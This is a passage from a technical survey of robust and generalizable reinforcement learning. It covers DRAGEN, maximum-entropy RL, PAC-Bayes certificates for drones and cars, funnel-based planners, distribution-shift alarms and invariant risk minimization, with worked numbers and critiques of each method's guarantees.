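The cost predictor addresses the problem of the repainted mug. Ren and Majumdar limit how quickly its output can change with *z*, so environments with very different costs must be far apart in *z*. As the policy learns to ignore colour, changing the colour no longer raises the cost, and the generated environments vary more in features that matter, such as a mug's opening.

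In the first experiment, a camera mounted on a pendulum faced a coloured backdrop with an elliptical landmark. The policy had to swing the pendulum up and balance it using the camera's images. Training used 200 backdrops, and the tests moved the landmark or changed its size. A score of 1 corresponds to a policy that receives the pendulum's true state instead of images:

| Training method | Training backdrops | Landmark closer | Farther | Smaller | Larger |
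|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added environments | 0.892 | 0.359 | 0.517 | 0.714 | 0.669 |
| Random pixel noise | 0.892 | 0.357 | 0.499 | 0.699 | 0.681 |
| DRAGEN | 0.858 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.761 | 0.740 |

DRAGEN scored 0.034 lower on the training backdrops and 0.047 to 0.073 higher on the changed ones, a trade-off similar to that of the robot that takes the long route. Its score still halved when the landmark moved closer to the centre. In a second version with handwritten digits as backdrops, removing the limit on the cost predictor lowered the test score for all seven digits.

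In the second experiment, a simulated arm learned to grasp using 255 objects and then tried 205 from other categories. With friction set to 0.4, it lifted 87.7% of the new objects after DRAGEN training, 81.4% after domain randomization with objects assembled from random shapes, and 74.8% with no added objects. Ren and Majumdar then tested three policies per method on a real arm with 40 household objects, which gave each method 120 attempts. DRAGEN's policies succeeded in 116, those trained with domain randomization in 108, and those with no added objects in 101. Adding the random shapes lowered the score on the original 255 objects, perhaps because the shapes looked so unlike real objects.

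These are good experimental results, but they come without a guarantee for the robot. The method uses a penalty because searching the Wasserstein set exactly was intractable, and it uses a predictor of the cost because it cannot compute gradients through the simulator that produces the true cost. The remaining bound covers only the predicted cost, and nothing limits the predictor's error on newly generated objects. No one established that the household objects lie within the set, either. Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021), in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, point out that guarantees from distributionally robust learning hold only inside a Wasserstein ball around the training distribution. Their planner handles disturbances with funnels, regions that provably contain the robot's path under any disturbance up to a fixed strength.

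### A standard method with some robustness built in

None of the training objectives described at the start mentions other environments, but one of them turns out to offer some protection anyway. SAC is a maximum-entropy method, which means that it maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big].$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the choice of action is. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log *n* if it chooses evenly among *n* actions. The coefficient α sets how much randomness counts relative to reward.

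Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that such training can maximize a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of changed transitions. The catch is that the agent has to train on a different reward from the one it is meant to secure. If the designer wants a robustly high return under a positive reward *r*, the agent should train on

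$$\bar r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=\frac1T\log r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t].$$

The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily, so the agent avoids them. The second term favours states whose outcome is already random, where an adversary has less to exploit. Computing this term requires knowing the transition probabilities, unless the randomness is the same everywhere and the term can be dropped. An agent that trains with SAC on the ordinary reward therefore also solves a robust problem, but for a different reward from the one its designer chose.

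The set contains the transition probabilities $\tilde p$ that stay within a budget ε, on average over the episodes the agent experiences in training:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}\Big]\le\epsilon.$$

The sum is large if a transition that was likely in training becomes rare. Because ε limits the total, the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine prove that ε is at least the policy's expected total entropy over the episode. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability for 100 steps, ε is at least 69, while for a nearly deterministic policy this lower bound is close to 0.

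It is hard to tell how much change such a budget allows. The measure is not zero for an unchanged environment, because every ratio is then 1 and the measure equals the logarithm of the number of ratios. With two actions and ten possible next states, that is log 20, or about 3 per step, whereas the policy's entropy is at most 0.69 per step. The entropy bound alone therefore does not show that the set includes even the original environment. In a worked example where the adversary shifts the next state by β, the condition has the form ½β² + constant ≤ ε, where ε is the budget. No shift is possible unless ε exceeds the constant, and the largest shift then grows only with the square root of the excess. Eysenbach and Levine also leave open how their set relates to the more usual KL sets, so a designer cannot use the theorem to request protection against, say, 10% more friction.

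In their experiments, an agent trained to push a puck to a goal without maximizing entropy always took the same route and almost always hit a newly added barrier. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, some of which still worked. When the researchers displaced the puck partway through an episode, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the larger displacements. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both kinds of agent succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent solved the task, and at larger distances neither did.

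## PAC-Bayes certificates for a drone and a car

A robust MDP protects against changes that the designer can write down as transition probabilities. A designer can't list every obstacle field a drone may have to cross, but can collect or simulate thousands of examples. PAC-Bayes theory uses such examples to produce a certificate, which is a proven upper bound on a policy's average cost in new environments from the same source. The bound is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) because it holds with high probability over the choice of examples. According to *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), researchers in robot learning increasingly use these bounds to certify policies and as the objective that training minimizes.

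### What goes into the bound

The bound of Majumdar and colleagues involves two distributions over policies. The designer fixes the prior, $Q_0$, in advance, and training produces the posterior, *Q*, from *N* environments drawn independently from a distribution *D*. Despite the names, the bound doesn't require anyone to believe the prior or apply Bayes' rule. It holds for any prior, though a poor one makes it loose.

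The bound includes a penalty for choosing policies after looking at the data, because such a choice favours policies that were lucky on that data. If 50 equally good policies all try the same 100 obstacle fields, some will collide less often by chance, and the training cost of the best performer will underestimate its cost on new fields. The KL divergence between *Q* and $Q_0$ measures how selective the choice was. With a uniform prior over 50 policies, it is 0 if the posterior keeps them all equally likely and log 50, about 3.9, if it puts all the probability on one.

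Gurgen and colleagues use this version of the bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$C_D(Q)\le\Big(\sqrt{C_S(Q)+b}+\sqrt{b}\Big)^2,\qquad b=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\log(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}.$$

As before, $C_S(Q)$ is the training cost and $C_D(Q)$ is the expected cost in new environments. The term *b* grows with the KL divergence and the confidence required, and shrinks as the number of training environments increases. As *b* approaches 0, the bound approaches the training cost.

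Suppose the training cost is 0.13, the KL divergence is 1 and δ is 0.01. With 4,000 environments, *b* is (1 + 9.45)/8,000, or about 0.0013, and the bound is (0.362 + 0.036)², or about 15.9%. With 100 environments, *b* is about 0.043 and the bound is 38.9%. Raising the confidence level by lowering δ to 0.001 increases the 4,000-environment bound only to 16.2%. Moving far from the prior increases it much more, to 74% at a KL divergence of 1,000.

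The square-root formula given at the start of the report gives different numbers for the same data. Both formulas simplify one inequality, which limits the KL divergence between two biased coins to 2*b*. One coin comes up "fail" with a probability equal to the training cost, and the other with a probability equal to the true cost. A computer can solve this inequality for the highest true cost it allows, as Majumdar and colleagues do for their final certificates:

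| Version of the bound | 100 environments | 4,000 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root formula | 33.7% | 16.6% |
| Formula used by Gurgen and colleagues | 38.9% | 15.9% |
| Exact solution | 30.7% | 15.6% |

The formula of Gurgen and colleagues beats the square-root one whenever its result is below 25%.

A held-out test is an alternative to all three. If one fixed policy had a cost of 13% in 4,000 environments that nobody had used to choose it, Hoeffding's inequality would bound its true cost at 15.4%. The advantage of a PAC-Bayes bound is that the designer can use the same environments to choose and certify the policy.

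### More data mostly improves the proof

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that has to cross fields of 20 to 40 cylinders. It measures distances along 20 rays and steers away from nearby obstacles. The 50 candidate policies differ in how strongly they react to obstacles in each direction. The cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the collision rate. The researchers set δ to 0.01 and estimated the true cost from 100,000 new fields:

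| Training environments | Certified cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Increasing the number of environments from 100 to 10,000 nearly halved the certified cost, mostly by tightening the bound, since the true cost barely changed.

They also used 1,000 simulated fields to certify a collision rate of at most 11.4% for a small drone. The real drone then crossed 18 of 20 new fields without a collision. This result is consistent with the certificate, but the theorem covers only fields from the simulator, and moving from the simulator to a real drone changes the environment.

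### Funnels

A certificate for a drone that trained in still air does not cover flight in wind. Gurgen and colleagues extend such certificates to a range of disturbances. Their robots have a small library of manoeuvres, such as changing to the left lane, and a feedback controller carries out each one. For each manoeuvre, a program uses the robot's equations of motion to compute a funnel, a region that contains every path the robot can take if it starts close enough to the planned position and the disturbance stays below a fixed strength. The program rounds the region outwards, so the funnel may be too large but not too small. One manoeuvre may follow another only if the end of the first funnel fits inside the beginning of the next, so the robot stays inside the chain of funnels from start to finish.

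Training computes the cost from the funnels instead of from the robot's path. If any part of a funnel touches an obstacle, the manoeuvre counts as a collision, even if the robot itself would have missed. Since the robot stays inside the funnels, it can hit only things that the funnels also hit. For a policy π in environment *E*, the real cost *c* under a disturbance *w* is therefore at most the funnel cost *C*:

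$$c(\pi,E,w)\le C(\pi,E)\quad\text{for every permitted disturbance } w.$$

A PAC-Bayes bound on the average funnel cost then also bounds the average real cost, as long as the wind stays within its limit. The certificate is thus average-case over environments and worst-case over disturbances.

A neural network chooses the manoeuvres by scoring each one. Gurgen and colleagues trained a distribution over such networks on one set of environments and drew 40 networks from it. They then used 4,000 other environments to assign a probability to each of the 40. The prior for this step is uniform over the 40 networks, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 40, or about 3.7, however many weights a network has.

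In one simulation, a car travels at 10 m/s on a five-lane highway and has to weave through slower traffic. It can change to the left lane, change to the right lane or stay where it is. Disturbances alter its forward speed by up to 0.5 m/s, its sideways speed by up to 1 m/s and its rate of turn by up to 0.25 radians per second. In the other simulation, a drone with a depth camera and seven manoeuvres flies among 50 cylinders. The wind accelerates it by up to 0.1 m/s², about a hundredth of gravity, and also twists it slightly. With δ at 0.01, the results were:

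| Planner | Certified cost | Measured cost, no disturbance | Measured cost, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with funnels | 16.23% | 13.77% | 14.44% |
| Car without funnels | 16.66% | 15.78% | 17.38% |
| Drone with funnels | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.0% |

Without funnels, the car's certificate held in calm conditions but failed when there were disturbances. The theorem applied only to an undisturbed car in that case, so the failure does not contradict it. The planner with funnels also did better in calm conditions, perhaps because keeping a whole funnel clear makes the car leave more room.

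The car attempts ten manoeuvres, and its cost is the share it fails to complete because of a collision, so these percentages are not collision rates. The bound of 16.23% means that the car completes at least 83.77% of its manoeuvres on average. Gurgen and colleagues interpret it as meaning that the car gets through at least 83.77% of new environments, but that does not follow. A car that crashed after completing nine manoeuvres in every run would have a cost of 10% and satisfy the certificate without getting through any environment. To certify the collision rate, the designer would have to set the cost of any collision to 1, as Majumdar and colleagues did.

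The proof also has a gap because it applies to a fixed sequence of manoeuvres, while the planner chooses each manoeuvre from what it observes at the time. A gust can change the drone's view enough for the planner to choose a different manoeuvre than it would have in still air, and the training cost does not include the funnels for that manoeuvre. Gurgen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that the effect is minor because the controllers keep the robot close to its planned path. Their measured costs fit that argument.

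The funnels cover only disturbances to the robot's motion. In the drone tests, the cylinders' sizes and positions came from the training distribution, and the car's test traffic came from the same generator as its training traffic. In terms of the five mechanisms, the certificates allow limited changes in the transitions but require the same distribution of starting states, which includes the obstacle layout. The drone's certificate would therefore not apply to a denser obstacle field, even in still air.

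### When the layouts change too

If the layouts come from a new distribution *D′*, the certificate still has some value as long as *D′* is close to *D*. Let ε be the total variation distance between them. As in the proof of the simulation lemma, one can draw an environment from each distribution in such a way that the two are identical with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise the policy's costs in them differ by at most 1. Therefore

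$$C_{D'}(Q)\le C_D(Q)+\varepsilon.$$

With ε = 0.10, the car's certificate rises from 16.23% to 26.23%. The added term cannot be smaller without a further assumption, because the change may replace environments where the policy always succeeds with ones where it always fails.

Majumdar and colleagues tested a similar extension that limits the KL divergence between the two distributions. They trained the wheeled robot in fields where small cylinders were more common and certified it for fields where every radius from 0.1 to 1.1 metres was equally likely. They also calculated what the certificate would have been if the training data had come from the changed fields:

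| Training environments | Certificate from the original fields | Certificate from the changed fields |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 9.6% |

Both certificates are for the changed fields, where the true cost was about 8% in every case. A certificate from 500 environments of the new kind was better than one from 10,000 of the old kind. The total variation distance in this example is about 0.15. Adding it to the 6.6% certificate for the original fields, computed from 10,000 environments, gives about 22%, slightly worse than the 18.5% from the KL limit.

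The researchers could calculate these distances because they had chosen both distributions. In a real deployment, nobody knows *D′*, and samples from it do not directly reveal ε. Obstacle positions are continuous, so two finite samples of fields will have no field in common even if they come from the same distribution, and comparing them directly would always give a distance of 1.

The true ε can also be 1 when the change is small. If every new field has 51 cylinders instead of 50, no field can occur under both distributions. The bound is then vacuous, although the drone may fly almost as well as before. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how similar two environments are. Its certificates are practical to compute for linear systems but still depend on how far the deployment distribution has moved.

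### Certifying an agent in a single environment

All the certificates above treat a whole environment as one data point. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) certifies agents that learn in a single environment, where the data points are the individual steps of the agent's episodes. These steps are not independent. A robot leaning left will probably still be leaning left one step later, so a thousand successive steps contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

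Their bound accounts for this through the mixing time τ, which is roughly the number of steps it takes for the agent's state to stop depending on where it started. Suppose there are *T* episodes of *H* steps, with rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted return of policies drawn from *Q* is at least the measured return minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_{\max}^2\,(1-\gamma^{2H})}{T\,(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\,\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\log\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

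The proof starts by showing that replacing the reward at a single step *h* changes the measured return, averaged over *T* episodes, by at most $\gamma^{h-1}r_{\max}/T$. Because each step has so little influence, the measured return is unlikely to be far from its expected value, though slow mixing weakens this conclusion by a factor of √τ. The amount of data this bound requires grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at γ = 0.99, whereas earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning required data in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 100 million.

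The bound is part of a training algorithm called PB-SAC, which mostly trains the agent with ordinary SAC. Every 20,000 steps, it collects 100 new episodes of 500 steps each, adjusts the mean and spread of *Q* to raise the certified return, and computes a certificate with δ = 0.1. The adjustment changes the policy abruptly, which leaves the critic's predictions out of date. PB-SAC therefore freezes the policy for a while and retrains the critic on 256 policies drawn from *Q*. Without this pause, the agent's performance dropped after every adjustment and then slowly recovered.

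Zitouni and colleagues tested PB-SAC on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Its returns were competitive with SAC's, and its certificates tightened as training went on. On HalfCheetah, the certificates were informative within the first 100,000 of a million steps.

The mixing time has a large effect on the certificate. With γ = 0.99, a KL divergence of 1 and all 100 episodes going into the bound, the penalty as a share of the highest possible return is:

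| Mixing time τ | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 43% |

Counting each whole episode as one independent data point, as Majumdar and colleagues do with environments, would give a penalty of about 18% regardless of the mixing time. Under these settings, the new bound improves on this only if the mixing time is below about 170.

Nobody knows the true mixing time of such a robot, so PB-SAC estimates it from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards fades. An estimate that is too high only loosens the certificate, but one that is too low makes it tighter than the theorem justifies. Zitouni and colleagues guard against low estimates by using the highest of several. They also tried fixed values from 1 to 1,000 on HalfCheetah and found the certificates still meaningful at the high end. But the theorem assumes the correct mixing time and has not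 been proved to hold with an estimated one.

The guarantee also applies to each certificate separately. A run of a million steps produces about 50 certificates, so with δ = 0.1, up to five could be wrong on average.

"Generalizable" in the paper's title refers to new episodes in the environment where the agent trained. The certificate accounts for the chance that the measured return was high by luck. It does not cover a HalfCheetah with a heavier torso, or even a new level from the same generator unless the training environment includes all the generator's levels.

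### Noticing that a certificate has lapsed

If deployment may bring changes that the certificate does not cover, the robot needs a way to detect them. The alarm of Farid and colleagues checks whether the robot's costs are still consistent with its certificate and outputs "worse", "not worse" or "unknown". An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound limits the average cost over all policies drawn from *Q*, but a deployed robot runs only one. Farid and colleagues therefore use a version that applies to the single policy drawn but has a larger penalty.

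The alarm answers "worse" if the average cost over *n* attempts exceeds the certified cost by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta')}{2n}}.$$

Here δ′ is the permitted false-alarm rate minus the certificate's own δ. If the user permits 5% and the certificate's δ is 1%, δ′ is 4%. The required margin is then 0.73 after three attempts, 0.40 after ten and 0.13 after a hundred.

This explains how the robot arm that trained on mugs could detect a change after only three bowls. Its certified failure rate was 10%, so its failure rate on the bowls had to exceed 83% to set off the alarm, and it must have failed to grasp all three. A milder change takes much longer to detect. If the failure rate rose from 10% to 20%, the alarm would need about 160 attempts to have an even chance of going off.

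An answer of "not worse" is also hard to get, because the average cost has to be below a certified *lower* limit on the training cost by a similar margin. A robot that fails at most 10% of the time in training would need at least 160 attempts without a failure.

In simulated tests with a drone, the alarm produced no false alarms or false all-clears, but it returned "unknown" when the new environments were only slightly harder or easier than the training ones. Users who are more concerned about false all-clears than false alarms can set a separate limit on the rate of each. In one test, Farid and colleagues allowed false alarms up to 90% of the time and false all-clears up to 10%, and the alarm then reported a change in many of the borderline cases.

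The drone tests also show the benefit of monitoring a policy's costs rather than its observations. In fields with only four obstacles, the policy's expected cost was within 0.02 of its training cost, so the change made almost no difference to performance. But two standard detectors that monitor the network's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the alarm of Farid and colleagues flagged 0.1%. On the real drone, the alarm detected the wind from a fan at full strength, about 5 m/s, within ten flights. The depth camera cannot detect wind, so the network's outputs alone would have given no direct sign of it. However, the alarm did not go off within ten flights in real fields with narrower gaps between obstacles.

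The theorem covers a single check after a fixed number of attempts. A robot that checked after every attempt and stopped at the first alarm would have many chances to raise a false one, so its overall false-alarm rate could exceed the permitted 5%. Farid and colleagues leave this continuous monitoring to future work. They also want to predict costs in advance, so that the alarm could go off before the robot fails.

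### An alarm that compares single steps

Prashant and colleagues test each transition as it happens instead of waiting for failures. They train five conditional autoencoders, neural networks that compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. The networks should do this well for transitions that were common in training and badly for unfamiliar ones. An alarm goes off if all five networks' errors reach a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers record reconstruction errors in the training environment, sort them from smallest to largest, and take the value a fraction δ of the way along the list.

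Calibration on ordinary transitions can limit only false alarms, but Prashant and colleagues state that it guarantees a true detection rate of 1 − δ, or 95% for δ = 0.05. A single network would reach that rate if its errors on changed transitions were, overall, at least as large as those on ordinary ones, but one cannot confirm this from the calibration data. Requiring all five networks to agree can also lower the detection rate.

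The limit on false alarms holds only if ordinary transitions are independent, but successive steps of an episode are not. With δ = 0.05, the threshold lies just above the smallest 5% of ordinary errors, so the limit allows up to 95% of ordinary transitions to set off the alarm. If the five networks' errors were independent, about 77% would. Setting δ to 0.95 would limit false alarms to about 5%, but the detection rate that Prashant and colleagues claim would also fall to 5%. They acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use several networks to reduce false alarms.

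| Alarm | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues | Proved limit, chosen by the user | Proved limit on false all-clears, but "unknown" has no limit |
| Prashant and colleagues | Limit from calibration, if transitions are independent | No limit without an assumption about changed transitions |

The detector performed better in experiments than this analysis of its guarantee might suggest. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated tasks. Half used the original environment, a quarter added random disturbances to the agent's actions, and a quarter changed physical parameters such as gravity or mass. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a changed case a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For changed environments, their detector's AUC ranged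 from 0.73 on a pendulum to 0.81 on the four-legged Ant, and was higher than those of the other transition-based detectors on all four tasks. The AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds, so it does not give the error rates at any particular one.

A transition detector can react before the robot fails, but it also reacts to harmless changes. For example, slightly weaker gravity than in training may make a task easier, but it will also make every transition a little unusual.

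### After the alarm

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) studied what a system should do once it detects a change. Its example was Pensieve, a reinforcement learning agent that chooses the picture quality for every few seconds of a streamed video. Pensieve outperformed a simple rule based on how much video the player had stored, as long as the network behaved as it had in training. On other networks it typically did worse than the rule, sometimes by a large margin.

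Rotman and colleagues tested three signs of uncertainty for deciding when to switch from Pensieve to the simple rule: unfamiliar network speeds, disagreement among five separately trained policies, and disagreement among five neural networks that predict the return. The system switched only after a sign had persisted for several steps, so that a single odd measurement would not trigger a switch. To compare the three versions fairly, they tuned the thresholds so that all three did equally well on familiar networks. Their preliminary results suggest that switching can preserve much of Pensieve's advantage on familiar networks while limiting the damage on unfamiliar ones, but the choice of sign made a large difference.

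The system has no certificate, and Rotman and colleagues set its thresholds by experiment. A threshold that is too sensitive makes the system stop using Pensieve on networks where it works well, and one that is too lax leaves Pensieve in control after it has stopped working. A limit on detection errors is not enough to choose the threshold, because the right choice also depends on how well the simple rule performs on the new network.

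## Learning what stays the same: invariant and causal methods

In the two-door example, a designer who knew that the exit stays behind the red door could guarantee a perfect score after the doors swapped sides. Invariant methods search the training data for such a stable relation, so the designer does not have to specify it. They assume that reward has the same causes in every environment, while other cues vary. A policy that responds only to the causes should keep working when everything else changes. In Pong, the agent should follow the ball and ignore the opponent's paddle.

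### Comparing environments instead of pooling them

The best-known method comes from supervised learning. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, motivate it with pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a network can learn to classify the landscape instead of the animal and then mislabel a cow on a beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from the other. This variation is a reason not to rely on grass to identify cows. Researchers usually pool and shuffle their data, which destroys this evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the data from each source separate and call each source an environment.

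They give a small numerical example. A program has to predict a number *Y* from two measurements. $X_1$ is a cause of *Y*, and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$X_1=\text{noise}(\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+\text{noise}(\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise}(1).$$

The number in brackets is the variance of the noise. There are two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best weights for predicting *Y* are:

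| Measurements used | Best weights at σ² = 10 | Best weights at σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the rule based on $X_1$ alone is the same in both environments, but it is much less accurate in training. At σ² = 10, its mean squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both measurements. However, if a broken sensor later reports $X_2$ as one million, the rule that uses both is off by more than 900,000, while the rule that uses only $X_1$ is as accurate as before.

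Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this comparison into a training objective. A representation Φ converts the raw input into features, and a predictor *w* converts the features into an answer. With $\mathrm{Err}_e$ for the average error in environment *e*, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}\mathrm{Err}_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\mathrm{Err}_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

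The constraint requires one predictor to make the best possible use of the features in each environment separately. In the example, any useful weighted sum that includes $X_2$ violates it. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so the practical version uses a penalty. The penalty measures how quickly the error in each environment would change if all the network's outputs were multiplied by a common factor slightly different from 1. It is zero if the outputs are already scaled as well as possible in every environment.

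### The theorem and its best-known test

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments can be invariant across all the environments that their model allows. The proof assumes that:

- *Y* is a linear function of some hidden causes, plus noise that averages zero and is independent of those causes.
- The program observes a linear mixture of the causes and other variables, from which the causes are recoverable. The other variables may depend on *Y* in any way.
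- The representation is linear, and there are more than $d-r+d/r$ training environments, where *d* is the number of measurements and *r* is the number of independent features that the representation keeps.
- The environments differ enough that each one rules out some further non-invariant predictors.

With 100 measurements and 10 features, the theorem requires more than 100 environments. Two random halves of one dataset do not count as two environments, because they have the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues tried and failed to prove a version for nonlinear representations, such as neural networks.

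The researchers tested a neural network on a task called Colored MNIST. The network had to classify handwritten digits as either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The researchers flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a network that read every digit perfectly would score only 75%. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

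| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by 17 points and raised test accuracy by 50.

The theorem does not explain this success, and the nonlinear network is not the only reason. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, and notes that even this version falls outside the theorem, because flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise to it.

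### Block MDPs

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Block MDPs in a family share hidden states, transitions and rewards, and differ only in how the state appears to the agent. For example, a dishwashing robot faces such a family if it works in kitchens that are identical except for their wallpaper.

Their main theorem assumes that every observation reveals the hidden state exactly, that each variable depends only on variables from the previous step, and that each environment alters a single variable. Under these assumptions, the agent needs to keep only the variables that determine the reward and their direct and indirect causes to predict future rewards in every environment in the family. The causes matter because the return includes later rewards. When an agent balances a pole on a cart, for example,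 the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting the return also requires their velocities.

To find these variables, Zhang and colleagues use invariant causal prediction, an older method that inspired IRM. It searches for variables whose linear relation to a target is the same in every training environment. They first use the reward as the target, then each variable the method finds, until no new ones appear. If the training environments vary in suitable ways, this procedure finds the right set with high probability. However, its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables because it tests subsets of them. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and a 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 variables if each colour value counts as one.

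For images, they instead train a network that splits each observation into a shared part and a part specific to the environment. A second network tries to guess the environment from the shared part, and training rewards the first network for making this impossible. The guarantee of finding the right variables does not extend to this version. Zhang and colleagues do bound how far a policy's value in the learned model can be from its true value:

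$$\frac{J_R+\gamma L J_D}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J_R$ and $J_D$ are the model's largest errors in predicting the reward and the next state, and *L* limits how quickly the policy's value changes between similar states. With γ = 0.99, *L* = 1 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is about 2, compared with a highest possible return of 100 if rewards are at most 1. But the bound covers a new environment only if the error limits also hold for that environment's observations. Training data cannot establish this, just as they could not establish the limit ξ in the simulation lemma.

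In one experiment, SAC agents learned to swing up a pole while receiving extra copies of the state measurements, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. The researchers added noise to the true measurements but not to the copies, which made agents more likely to rely on the copies. The new method had a much smaller generalization gap than SAC trained on both environments, with or without an IRM penalty. In another experiment, the method learned to predict the movements of a simulated running robot against a single coloured background. Its predictions were poor on new backgrounds because one environment gave it no way to separate the background from the robot.

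### Invariant Policy Optimization

Zhang and colleagues' network learns a model of how the environment behaves. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, look only for the causes of good actions, which may be simpler. They divide the training environments into domains, such as rooms with red keys and rooms with green keys, and replace IRM's error with the return:

$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi}\;\sum_{d}R(\pi\circ\Phi,M_d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi}R(\bar\pi\circ\Phi,M_d)\;\text{ for every training domain } d.$$

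Their algorithm, IPO, gives each domain its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. For each domain in turn, PPO updates that domain's policy to raise the averaged policy's return there, while the other policies stay fixed. If this process reaches a Nash equilibrium, the averaged policy satisfies the constraint under mild technical conditions. As with PAIRED, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

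Sonar and colleagues first tested IPO on a linear control problem with 20 useful sensor readings and 1,000 distracting ones. The distracting readings also depended on the state, but in a different way in each domain. The table gives the average cost in a new domain, where lower is better and the best possible cost is 32.1:

| Training domains | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, two-layer policy | IPO |
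|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 |

IPO's advantage depended on the number of distracting readings. With only 100 of them and five domains, IPO had a cost of 42.5, higher than the two-layer policy's 36.3.

The evidence from the other two experiments is weaker. In a small grid world, agents trained with red and green keys had to open a door with a grey one. Both methods averaged 0.94 in training. With grey keys, IPO averaged 0.85 and PPO 0.80, but PPO's results varied more than IPO's over ten training runs, enough that the difference could be due to chance.

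In the last experiment, a simulated robot learned to open doors with a hook. The hinge friction was 0 or 0.1 in training and 1.1 to 1.5 in the test. At a friction of 1.5, IPO succeeded 81.0% of the time and PPO 78.2%, but the results varied widely across each method's five runs. The methods differed more clearly in technique, as IPO learned to hook the handle in all five runs, while PPO pushed with the outside of the hook in three of its runs. Pushing this way works when the hinge is loose but is less reliable when it is stiff.

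Sonar and colleagues did not prove a bound on the return in new domains, and left this to future work. IPO's constraint also assumes that a single policy is optimal in every training domain. Even when such a policy exists, it may be hard to find, as in the hidden-path trees of Malik and colleagues.

### Shortcuts that look invariant

A shortcut can satisfy the IRM constraint by accident. Suppose two cues, A and B, accompany the correct answer. Their strengths are 3 and 1 in one training environment, and 1 and 3 in the other. Neither cue is stable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both environments, so a predictor based on the sum satisfies the constraint. It fails in an environment where both cues indicate the wrong answer. A third training environment in which both strengths are 1 would have shown that the sum is unstable.

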